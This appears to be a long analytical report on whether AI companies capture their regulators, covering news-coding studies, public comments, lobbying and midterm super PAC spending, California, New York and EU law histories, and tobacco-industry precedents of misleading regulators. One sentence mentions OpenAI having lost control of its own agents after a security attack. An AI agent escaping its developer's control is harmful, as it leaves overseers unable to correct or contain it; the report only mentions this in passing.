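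California's later law, SB 53, fits that account, since it lets large developers write their own safety frameworks. But legislators who had never heard from a company might have chosen the same design if they thought testing methods were too immature for detailed rules. Amodei's argument could have been both correct and in Anthropic's interest, and the text of the law does not show which consideration persuaded legislators.

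Google's requests to the EU in 2021 offer a slightly better test of influence because they had different results. Google asked for the AI Act to exclude open-source software, arguing that it was critical to innovation, and the final Act exempts much of it. Google also asked the EU to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, saying that using them would make it hard to comply with the draft's dataset requirements. The final Act contains no explicit exemption for those technologies. Listing only Google's successes would therefore exaggerate its power. The open-source exemption is also ambiguous evidence of Google's influence, since universities and volunteers release open-source software too and had their own reasons to want it.

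### Counting mechanisms in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to quantify industry influence by coding 100 news articles. They used earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions among seven experts to compile a list of 27 "capture mechanisms" in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, elusion of law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

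Seventy-five of the 100 articles came from Reuters. The team searched Google News for stories on AI policy in three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which covered the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. From the 24,629 results, the team kept only articles from Reuters, which an earlier analysis of news sites had rated the most reliable. It narrowed these to 181 by headline and sampled 75. The other 25 articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. A summary for general readers, the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, describes all 100 articles as published around the four events, but the team applied that condition only to the Reuters articles.

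Two members of the team coded each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a single set of labels. In one case, a coder had classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defense startup as economic coercion of a government. The team dropped the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Such discussions catch mistakes, but the coders initially agreed so little that another pair could easily have reached a different total.

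The coders' findings depended heavily on the source of the articles. The final total was 249 instances, 170 of them in the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles contained none, and all 11 were from Reuters.

| | 25 articles from the researchers' forum | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Average mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with a "revolving door" between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
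| Articles with the "red tape" narrative | 28% | 11% |
| Articles with the "regulation stifles innovation" narrative | 24% | 13% |

Advocacy was the second most common mechanism in the interviews by Wei and colleagues, but lobbying appeared in just 3% of the Reuters articles, probably because lobbyists do most of their work where reporters cannot see it. Lawsuits and fines are easier to report because they produce public documents. Counts from news articles therefore reflect which kinds of conduct journalists can report more than which kinds are most common.

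That may help explain why "elusion of law" was the most frequent category apart from influence over knowledge and debate. It covers conduct against the letter or spirit of the law, mostly companies disregarding or misinterpreting antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor laws. It also includes moving work to places with weaker rules, retaliating against whistleblowers or regulators, and bribery. The coders used "misinterpret" when a company insisted it was acting legally, such as one that asked users to either pay or consent to the processing of their personal data.

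Most of this is evasion or simple lawbreaking. Infringing copyright does not change copyright law, so it fails the two-part test for capture however much harm it does. Birhane and colleagues respond that repeated violations can create a de facto law under which AI companies escape scrutiny. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described a similar route, in which companies copy Uber by disrupting existing rules until the authorities have to legalize what they do. Evasion would lead to capture only once the authorities had changed the rules and the public was worse off as a result.

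About half of the articles contained at least one narrative that Birhane and colleagues thought companies or officials used to justify capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of all articles) and that it is red tape (15%), followed by appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about an AI race, and to competitiveness. Wei's interviewees reported much the same arguments in early 2024. This is decent evidence that the arguments circulate widely, though it does not show that they are false or insincere.

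One of the 27 mechanisms is "government adopting industry framing". An official who says that Europe must cut red tape to compete may have got the idea from a lobbyist or believed it for decades, and a news story rarely shows which. The coders did not have to show that a company had changed a policy or that the public was worse off. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify its causes. Their 249 instances are reports of possible influence and alleged lawbreaking, and calling them all "capture mechanisms" makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

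### What companies tell regulators in writing

Public comments show more directly what companies say to government. When a US federal agency proposes a rule or requests information, anyone can submit a comment, and the agency must consider comments on a proposed rule before finalizing it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies. Its initial set of 13,698 comments fell to 2,664 after the removal of duplicates and comments shorter than two pages.

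A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited. In comments that the researchers had marked by hand, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and about four in five of its extractions were correct. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They used a statistical model to compare types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and allowing for differences between organizations and between proposals.

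Companies cited less than every other kind of commenter except individuals. At the same length, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from companies, and comments from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies, so Tran and colleagues suggest that companies leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

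About half of the company comments cited the company's own material, which was not unusual. The researchers had expected companies to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as a study of food-industry submissions on public health had found. Thirty-eight commenters produced 55% of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups and 10 companies.

Tran and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. Wagner's theory concerns the volume of material an agency has to read, and comparing comments at equal length cannot show whether companies send more. Citations also don't measure a company's main advantage, its knowledge of its own products. A developer could describe unpublished test results for ten pages without citing anything, and former Environmental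 Protection Agency officials have said in a survey that they value comments containing data. The company category also covers businesses of every kind, so its average may not describe frontier developers.

A similar objection applies to the terms in the paper's title. An "honest broker" widens the choices open to policymakers, while an "issue advocate" narrows them. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers and companies as issue advocates, but they did not record which policies a comment supported, and a campaign group that cites 30 sources in favor of a single policy is still an advocate.

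Tran and colleagues could not test whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals and requests have not led to regulation. Research on other federal rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others showing that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. However, Alexander Love examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed and rejected comments from well-resourced groups, which helped protect the rule in court. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore overstate the company's influence.

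Large computer-based comparisons of commenters' requests with the final rules have found weak associations at best. But such comparisons start from a published proposal, and one of Wei's interviewees thought the most important stage might come before anyone has drafted one. If a company persuades officials at that stage to leave a requirement out, it has no reason to ask for its removal later, and comparing comments with the final rule will show no influence.

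## Lobbying records, election spending and the positions AI companies take

Federal lobbying records cover some of what companies tell officials before a rule is drafted. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a company that lobbies Congress or federal agencies to report every quarter how much it spent, which issues and bills its lobbyists worked on, and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted, though it need not report what they asked for.

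### Federal lobbying totals

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 review by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

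The $7.5 million may be too high. An Albanian news report, 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), puts the total for the same companies and quarter at almost $6 million, which would still be a record. The gap is similar for the second quarter, where POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million but the company figures in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) add up to $4.4 million. Double counting is one possible cause. Outside lobbying firms report their income from each client, and a company's own report already includes what it paid them, so adding the two counts that money twice.

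Older technology companies spend considerably more. In the table below, the first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), except Amazon's, which is from Quartz (2026), and Anthropic's, which is from Issue One.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
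|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.36 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company. In 2025 it spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Here too, the totals differ by source. Issue One gives $5.3 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the second quarter, perhaps because it includes other subsidiaries.

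These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic's record $1.97 million in lobbying spending for the second quarter equals about 15 minutes of its third-quarter revenue. Money therefore does little to limit how much a frontier developer can lobby, and a low total does not mean that a company has little influence.

### What the lobbying reports leave out

A company files one total for everything it lobbied on. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, among other subjects. Henshall (2024) noted in TIME that nobody knew how much of the big companies' lobbying concerned AI. AI lobbying also covers more than safety rules. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* reports that Amba Kak, co-director of the research group AI Now Institute, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation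 as about winning government support for the industry. Federal support for building data centers, or permission to sell advanced chips to China, may be worth more to some companies than any change to a safety law.

The reports also omit a company's position. Issue One accuses Meta of working behind the scenes to add language to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry complete immunity from child safety and privacy claims. A quarterly report would show that Meta had lobbied on the bill, but not whether it had asked for weaker or stricter rules. The omission matters because, as Henshall reported, many companies publicly took a cooperative stance on regulation but tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings.

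An employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their working time for the company on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who dines with senators twice a year does not qualify. Work on an official advisory committee does not count as lobbying either. Issue One notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Federal reports also generally leave out grants to universities and think tanks, as well as lobbying of state governments, even though states have passed every frontier AI law in the country.

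Counting lobbyists avoids some of these problems but creates others. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, overwhelmingly for corporate interests (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). But a lobbyist who spends all year on AI safety bills counts the same as one who raises AI in a single meeting about hospital software. Corporate clients also disagree with one another. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, whose members stand to lose from AI-generated music, paid registered lobbyists more in 2025 than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government.

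Companies may also lobby over how officials enforce existing law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If either company asked a friendly member of Congress to have the inquiry narrowed, the public record would probably not show it.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

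Election records show companies' positions more clearly than lobbying records do, because an election advertisement has to support or oppose someone. Most of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. By late September 2026, AI developers and leading industry figures had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). In July, Quartz had put the industry's commitments at $265 million or more. The totals differ partly because a committee can announce money long before it receives or spends it.

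The two main networks disagree about regulation. Leading the Future wants light national rules in place of state laws, and an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors supplied much of its money. Public First supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to that network's super PAC, Public First Action, half of it in late July. According to Issue One, Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025 and pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to them. The side that wants fewer rules seems to have more money, but Anthropic's donations show that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to tell POGO that all of the money was on the side of no regulation.

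The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), The Intercept's analysis of federal records, found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). He lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, in June. Groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting Bores, and many things besides AI affect a crowded local primary, so the result doesn't show that Leading the Future bought the seat. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

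Leading the Future spent more cautiously in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races, while its network reported $34 million in cash. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Intermediaries like these can hide who ultimately receives a payment, so even election records are incomplete.

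Industry-backed candidates then did badly. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the super PACs supported also lost. Public First, which was not a neutral observer, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats won control of Congress, which *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes partly to voters' anger about AI data centers.

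White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the crypto and AI industries' super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These sums combine both industries' money, and a week earlier AI groups had put very little into contested races, so the figures probably reflect crypto's bad bets more than AI's.

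Donors can benefit from election spending even when their candidate loses or would have won anyway. White found that most of the races the two industries spent in were safe seats for their candidates. Spending there can't change the result, but it can make the winner grateful. Unspent money can also work as a threat. A state legislator who saw millions of dollars spent attacking Bores might decide not to write the next AI bill, and that decision would not appear in any record. However, Peltzman's model predicts that politicians will side with the public when voters are paying attention, and the midterms gave politicians good reason to think voters were. The votes of the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will be better evidence of what the money achieved than how often the donors' candidates won.

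### How California's first bill became its second

Bill histories, unlike spending records, make it possible to compare what a company asked for with what legislators did. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was much more demanding than the later SB 53. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The Attorney General could sue developers that failed to comply.

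In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener asking for amendments that would narrow the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred and drop a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division. In August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee removed the proposed agency, restricted penalties before harm, and eliminated the threat of perjury prosecution for false safety statements. It also replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take "reasonable care", a weaker and more familiar legal standard. Wiener said the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

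The link between a company's request and a weaker text is unusually clear here, which makes this good evidence of industry influence but weaker evidence of capture. Academics and open-source developers had also objected to the bill, and a committee that exists to control state spending had its own reason to cut a new agency. Anthropic's argument about the immaturity of AI testing may also have been right. People will judge the weaker text a loss to the public if they think a regulator must be able to act before a disaster, and an improvement if they think regulators would have enforced the wrong precautions.

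Governor Newsom vetoed the amended bill in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost without regard to where people would use them, so smaller but equally dangerous models might escape regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules belonged at the federal level. Opponents outside the industry included the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic, however, had concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, had called for it to pass. With so many people and companies taking sides, it is hard to attribute the veto to any of them.

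Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, left out the general duty of care and the shutdown requirement. Newsom had meanwhile asked a panel of academics for advice, and its June 2025 report favored transparency, whistleblower protection and independent checks. This advice is the best alternative explanation for the lighter design, although one of the panel's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up. But the panel's advice does not explain why the legislature deleted a requirement for annual audits from 2030, since the report supported outside verification. Legislators also cut the maximum fine to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation that caused serious harm was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered.

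OpenAI lobbied for a different change, asking Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had committed to comparable federal or European arrangements. The law passed over OpenAI's objections and without a general exemption, but it allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's.

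### New York's rewrite

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher than the version that takes effect in January 2027. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops that ban and cuts the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Whether a developer had to comply with the June version depended mainly on how much it had spent on training, while the final version reserves the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

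Technology trade groups had lobbied for New York's AI bill to be vetoed or heavily changed before Governor Kathy Hochul's office proposed replacing most of its text with that of California's law. In negotiations, the bill's sponsors kept some provisions the governor wanted to remove, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and gained a new state office to oversee developers. Because the negotiations were private, it is difficult to tell whether a company, the governor's lawyers or a wish for matching laws led to a particular deletion. Hochul said publicly that New York and California, the two leading technology states, should have a common standard. She announced the deal in December 2025, days after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and a law close to California's may have seemed easier to defend.

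The removal of the release ban deserves more suspicion than any other change. The aim of sharing a common standard with California could explain it, but California's lack of such a ban also needs explaining, and SB 1047 is part of that explanation.

### The European Union's rules and their delay

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI by its use and had no rules for general-purpose models. As these models improved, European legislators considered treating them as "high-risk", which would have brought heavy duties. OpenAI argued against this in a 2022 paper to officials, writing that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not a high-risk system by itself. TIME obtained the paper and published it in 2023. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, but it imposed separate duties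 on all their developers, such as involving independent experts in testing.

That November the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules, and the governments also hoped to build a European industry that could compete with the American one. They lost on the main point, since the final Act has binding rules. But only developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must test for and reduce severe risks, and the Act does not require them to use independent experts. Restricting these duties to such models benefited most small developers but not the largest American ones.

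The EU retreated again after the Act had passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In November the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. As The National Law Review reported, the amendments on AI entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some (a 16-month delay) and August 2028 for others (a 12-month delay).

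The companies' request can explain only part of this result. The bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems were badly behind schedule, so companies would have had to comply with unfinished requirements, and several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that were to enforce the rules. The EU also refused the part of the request that mattered most to frontier developers by keeping in force the duties for general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025. The Omnibus was therefore not a victory for OpenAI or Google over frontier safety rules. The delay most harms the people whom high-risk systems assess, such as job applicants and borrowers.

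### Attempts to override state law

In the United States, a company that dislikes several state laws can lobby Congress to override them all at once. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Issue One described the technology companies that pushed for the ban as trying to cash in on years of lobbying. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again in the annual defense bill at the end of the year and failed.

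In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration judged too burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York and Illinois both finished their AI laws in 2026.

A federal override of state laws is the clearest potential case of capture in AI law, because it would remove existing protections and might not replace them. Supporters reasonably argue that a developer releasing one model nationwide would otherwise have to obey 50 sets of rules, and that a good national law would be simpler for everyone. An override should be judged by what it would replace the state laws with. The ban on state AI regulation proposed in 2025 contained no federal safety duties, which is hard to explain by a wish for uniformity alone. The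 industry was divided on the ban. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it and asked for a federal transparency standard.

Opponents of SB 1047 got the veto they wanted, but companies failed to stop SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's binding rules for general-purpose models. The California and New York laws do, however, set smaller fines and grant weaker powers to act before harm occurs than the first bill in each state proposed.

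### Do developers want rules that shut out rivals?

Some critics worry instead that companies get too much regulation because they ask for it. Their suspicion grew in 2026. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it. In September Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the call. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. It also proposed that the developer of a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

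In December the news site Axios described the companies as begging to be slowed down because they did not trust themselves or each other. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted this and added that perhaps they just wanted to block new competitors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He had made the same charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were hurting start-ups.

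The columnist Timothy Carney argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that "capture" is the wrong word, because big business created these regulations and so has no need to capture them. The headline calls the result "regulatory robbery". The distinction makes little difference to the two-part test of whether industry caused a policy that harms the public, which applies to new rules as much as to old agencies. But Carney's version also requires the companies to have originated the rules, and the history of California's laws does not support that stronger claim. Wiener wrote SB 1047 against the wishes of most large developers, and Anthropic's main contribution was to ask for a less demanding bill.

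The suspicion has a sound economic basis. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Stigler said much the same about airlines. Whether this holds for AI depends on how much a rule costs companies of different sizes.

Suppose an annual audit costs $10 million regardless of the developer's size. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 2% of its revenue, while one with $68 billion, Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter, would pay less than 0.02%. This rule favors the larger company. If the law instead required monitoring that used 2% of the computing power in every training run, both companies would give up about the same share of their computing budgets, and the larger one would gain no obvious advantage. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would favor the smaller company.

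The usual reply to Sacks is that the revenue threshold in current state laws spares start-ups from the heaviest duties. This is a strong reply to the claim about start-ups in general, since very few of them train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold at all. New York's rewrite of its law also helped start-ups, because the first version would have imposed the full duties on a young company that had raised a lot of money for computing but sold little.

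The $500 million threshold does not rule out regulatory capture. A start-up that reaches it takes on the heavier duties just as it becomes a serious rival, and investors may take that into account much earlier. The companies that most threaten OpenAI and Anthropic are already large, and a rule can hurt one large rival more than another. For example, restricting the release of model weights would matter most to companies whose business depends on giving them away. Legislators can also lower the threshold later.

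OpenAI's change of position shows how hard it is to infer a company's motives from its lobbying. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, the company warned about the burden on smaller developers and wrote that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." A year later it asked for costlier rules. By then it had strengthened its own security after the attack on Hugging Face, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Since OpenAI had already borne much of that cost, it would lose little if the law required the same of everyone else, while competitors that had not would have to catch up. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described this motive. But a company that had just lost control of its own agents might ask for the same rules because it had learned how dangerous weak security was, and the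 timing fits both explanations equally well.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 raises the same problem. When it endorsed the bill in September 2025, it said the requirements would put into law what it and other frontier developers were already doing. Anthropic would therefore have to change little to comply. So would OpenAI and Google, which had similar safety policies, so it is unclear which rival the law would shut out.

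Accusations of capture can also serve a company's interests. An investor in AI start-ups who wants no safety rules gains from persuading voters that every such rule is a trick by Anthropic, which is easier to argue in public than that safety testing costs too much. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI cited concern for small companies to argue against a law that largely spared them. Sacks comes from an industry that funds start-ups, and Amodei runs a company that could profit from rules, but neither fact makes the speaker wrong. If a financial interest is a reason to doubt companies that ask for regulation, it is also a reason to doubt Leading the Future's donors. Dickinson expects the largest companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, which they would also be doing if they weakened those rules.

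The exact text a company supports would be better evidence of its motives. A developer trying to exclude rivals should prefer high fixed costs, such as license fees and long applications, and resist exemptions for small companies. It should also prefer rules that match its current practice to rules that would force it to change. A developer that mainly fears the technology should accept terms that hurt it more than its rivals. These could include fines set as a share of revenue, auditors chosen by the state, liability for damage its models cause, or a rule that lets regulators stop its next training run.

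Amodei's November plan does fairly well on this test, because the power to block training and the 60-to-90-day wait would apply first to whoever had the strongest model. But its effect would depend heavily on what a model must be "much stronger" than. If the comparison is with any existing model, the wait would slow the leader and give followers time to catch up. If it is with the developer's own previous model, a follower making a large jump would also have to wait, and the leader might keep its position.

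Proposing strict rules in an essay is also easier than complying with them. A company can call for rules that Congress seems unlikely to pass and then work to soften the bills that might pass. A federal requirement to disclose what lobbyists request in committee would let the public expose this by comparing those requests with the company's public proposals. California's SB 1047 is one of the few bills for which the letters are public. In 2024 Anthropic asked the state to narrow its power under the bill to act before harm occurred, and in 2026 Amodei proposed giving government the power to block training before harm occurs. Models had become far more capable in between, which could justify the change. Observers could test that explanation by seeing whether Anthropic defends the power in full once it appears in a bill that has the votes to pass.

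## Internal company documents from tobacco, chemicals and oil

Letters and lobbying reports record what a company asked for, but finding out what its managers believed at the time usually takes a lawsuit. In the discovery stage of an American civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant papers before trial, and a judge can punish a company that destroys them. Researchers can then compare the company's memos with what it was telling regulators and customers in the same years. Such files can supply the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss require.

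The US government sued the major cigarette companies in 1999 under a federal racketeering law. After a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in 2006. Her opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, contains more than 4,000 findings of fact and found fraud in "most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged. Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, said the ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. But the companies' lawyer told the appeals court that they "haven't challenged" any of the findings of fact, and the court unanimously upheld nearly all of the ruling on liability. Both details come from the Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a 2010 brief by the winning side that quotes Kessler's findings at length.

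Even a court order does not always preserve a company's internal documents. According to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, eleven senior Philip Morris executives violated an order to preserve documents, and the court fined the company $2.75 million. The contents of the missing documents are unknown.

### How cigarette companies paid for doubt

In 1953 the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a joint response to public alarm about smoking and cancer. In January 1954 they published a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which they said they believed their products were not harmful to health and promised to fund objective research. The industry maintained for more than forty years that the link between smoking and disease was an open question.

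At first this position had some basis. The companies had already identified many carcinogens in smoke, but Kessler found that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's 1964 report. The companies maintained the position long afterward. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". The Tobacco Institute, a lobbying and publicity body on which the companies spent more than $600 million, acknowledged in an internal document that its basic position might be "subject to a finding, that we are making false or misleading statements".

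The industry also paid for research through its Council for Tobacco Research. A scientific board decided which outside studies the Council would fund, but a second program, Special Projects, bypassed the board. According to *Sackman v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 1996), the companies chose the Special Projects studies themselves on their lawyers' advice. Liggett, one of the manufacturers, said the program funded work that might help in lawsuits or congressional hearings, which is legal to fund. Kessler found that the companies' lawyers had directed research to produce favorable results, and that the companies had cited the results as disinterested science without disclosing who had paid.

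Indoor Air International presented itself as a learned society, but Philip Morris and British American Tobacco funded it and the law firm Covington & Burling ran it. All billing went through the firm "to avoid any direct connection to the industry".

Working through lawyers could also help a company keep research secret. Attorney-client privilege generally lets a company withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice, so that clients can speak frankly. If a law firm commissions a study, the company may claim that the results are privileged too. The tobacco companies withheld many documents from the government by claiming privilege or similar protections. They gave up many of these claims when the government challenged them, and the court rejected others. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *RICO Privilege Downgrades Collection* now holds the released papers.

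Privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud. But a plaintiff must first offer some evidence of fraud to use that exception, and the best evidence may be in the withheld files. An AI developer that expected a safety evaluation to go badly could have its law firm commission the work so that privilege might cover the results.

### "Light" cigarettes and the official test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured tar with a machine that took a two-second, 35-milliliter puff every minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Many light cigarettes had ventilation holes that let in air and diluted the smoke, so the machine collected less tar. A smoker could get more tar than the machine did by taking bigger puffs or blocking some of the holes. Suppose a regular cigarette gave 15 milligrams of tar on the machine and a light one gave 10. A smoker who drew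 50% more smoke than the machine from the light cigarette would take in the same 15 milligrams.

The Department of Justice's 2008 Supreme Court brief in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* quotes an August 1967 memo in which Philip Morris's head of research called the smoking machine's data "erroneous and misleading". He wrote that smokers of diluted cigarettes seemed to take larger puffs and get about the same amount of smoke. By 1974 the company had built a simulator that could copy how a particular person smoked. A 1975 study using it found that people who normally smoked regular Marlboros took in no less smoke from Marlboro Lights.

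The companies had a serious defense because they had followed the official test, which measured tar with a smoking machine. The FTC said in 1966 that it would not object to factual statements of tar content based on the test. It knew that people smoked differently from the machine but thought the figures would still help smokers compare brands. R.J. Reynolds (2010) told the Supreme Court that labels such as "light" accurately summarized the machine's measurements and that nobody disputed this.

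Accurate figures can still mislead. In the 1980s the FTC objected to advertisements for Barclay cigarettes because smokers compressed the cigarettes' ventilation channels and the testing machine did not. An appeals court agreed that the advertised figure was deceptive, although literally true. The FTC's 1966 guidance also carried the condition that companies not suggest any reduction in health hazards. Kessler based the companies' liability on more than the word "light". She found that they had run sophisticated campaigns to make light brands seem less harmful while knowing that these brands were not.

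Philip Morris's statements to the FTC are more damaging than the labels. In 1983 the agency asked for comments on whether smokers compensated for diluted smoke. Philip Morris replied that the question was irrelevant and concealed its 1975 study by not mentioning it. The FTC asked again in 1997, and in 1998 Philip Morris and three other companies answered that compensation was a "hypothesized" phenomenon with "highly equivocal" evidence. Philip Morris, at least, was misreporting, because its own head of research had described compensation 31 years earlier.

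The cigarettes themselves are a less clear case of test gaming. They did better on the machine than in ordinary use because people smoked them differently, not because the cigarettes detected the test, as Volkswagen's software did. The 1967 memo also described larger puffs as "defeating the purpose of dilution", which suggests that at least one executive had thought of ventilation as a way to reduce what smokers took in. The design may have begun as an honest attempt at a milder cigarette and become a deception once the company knew it did not work and sold it as less harmful anyway.

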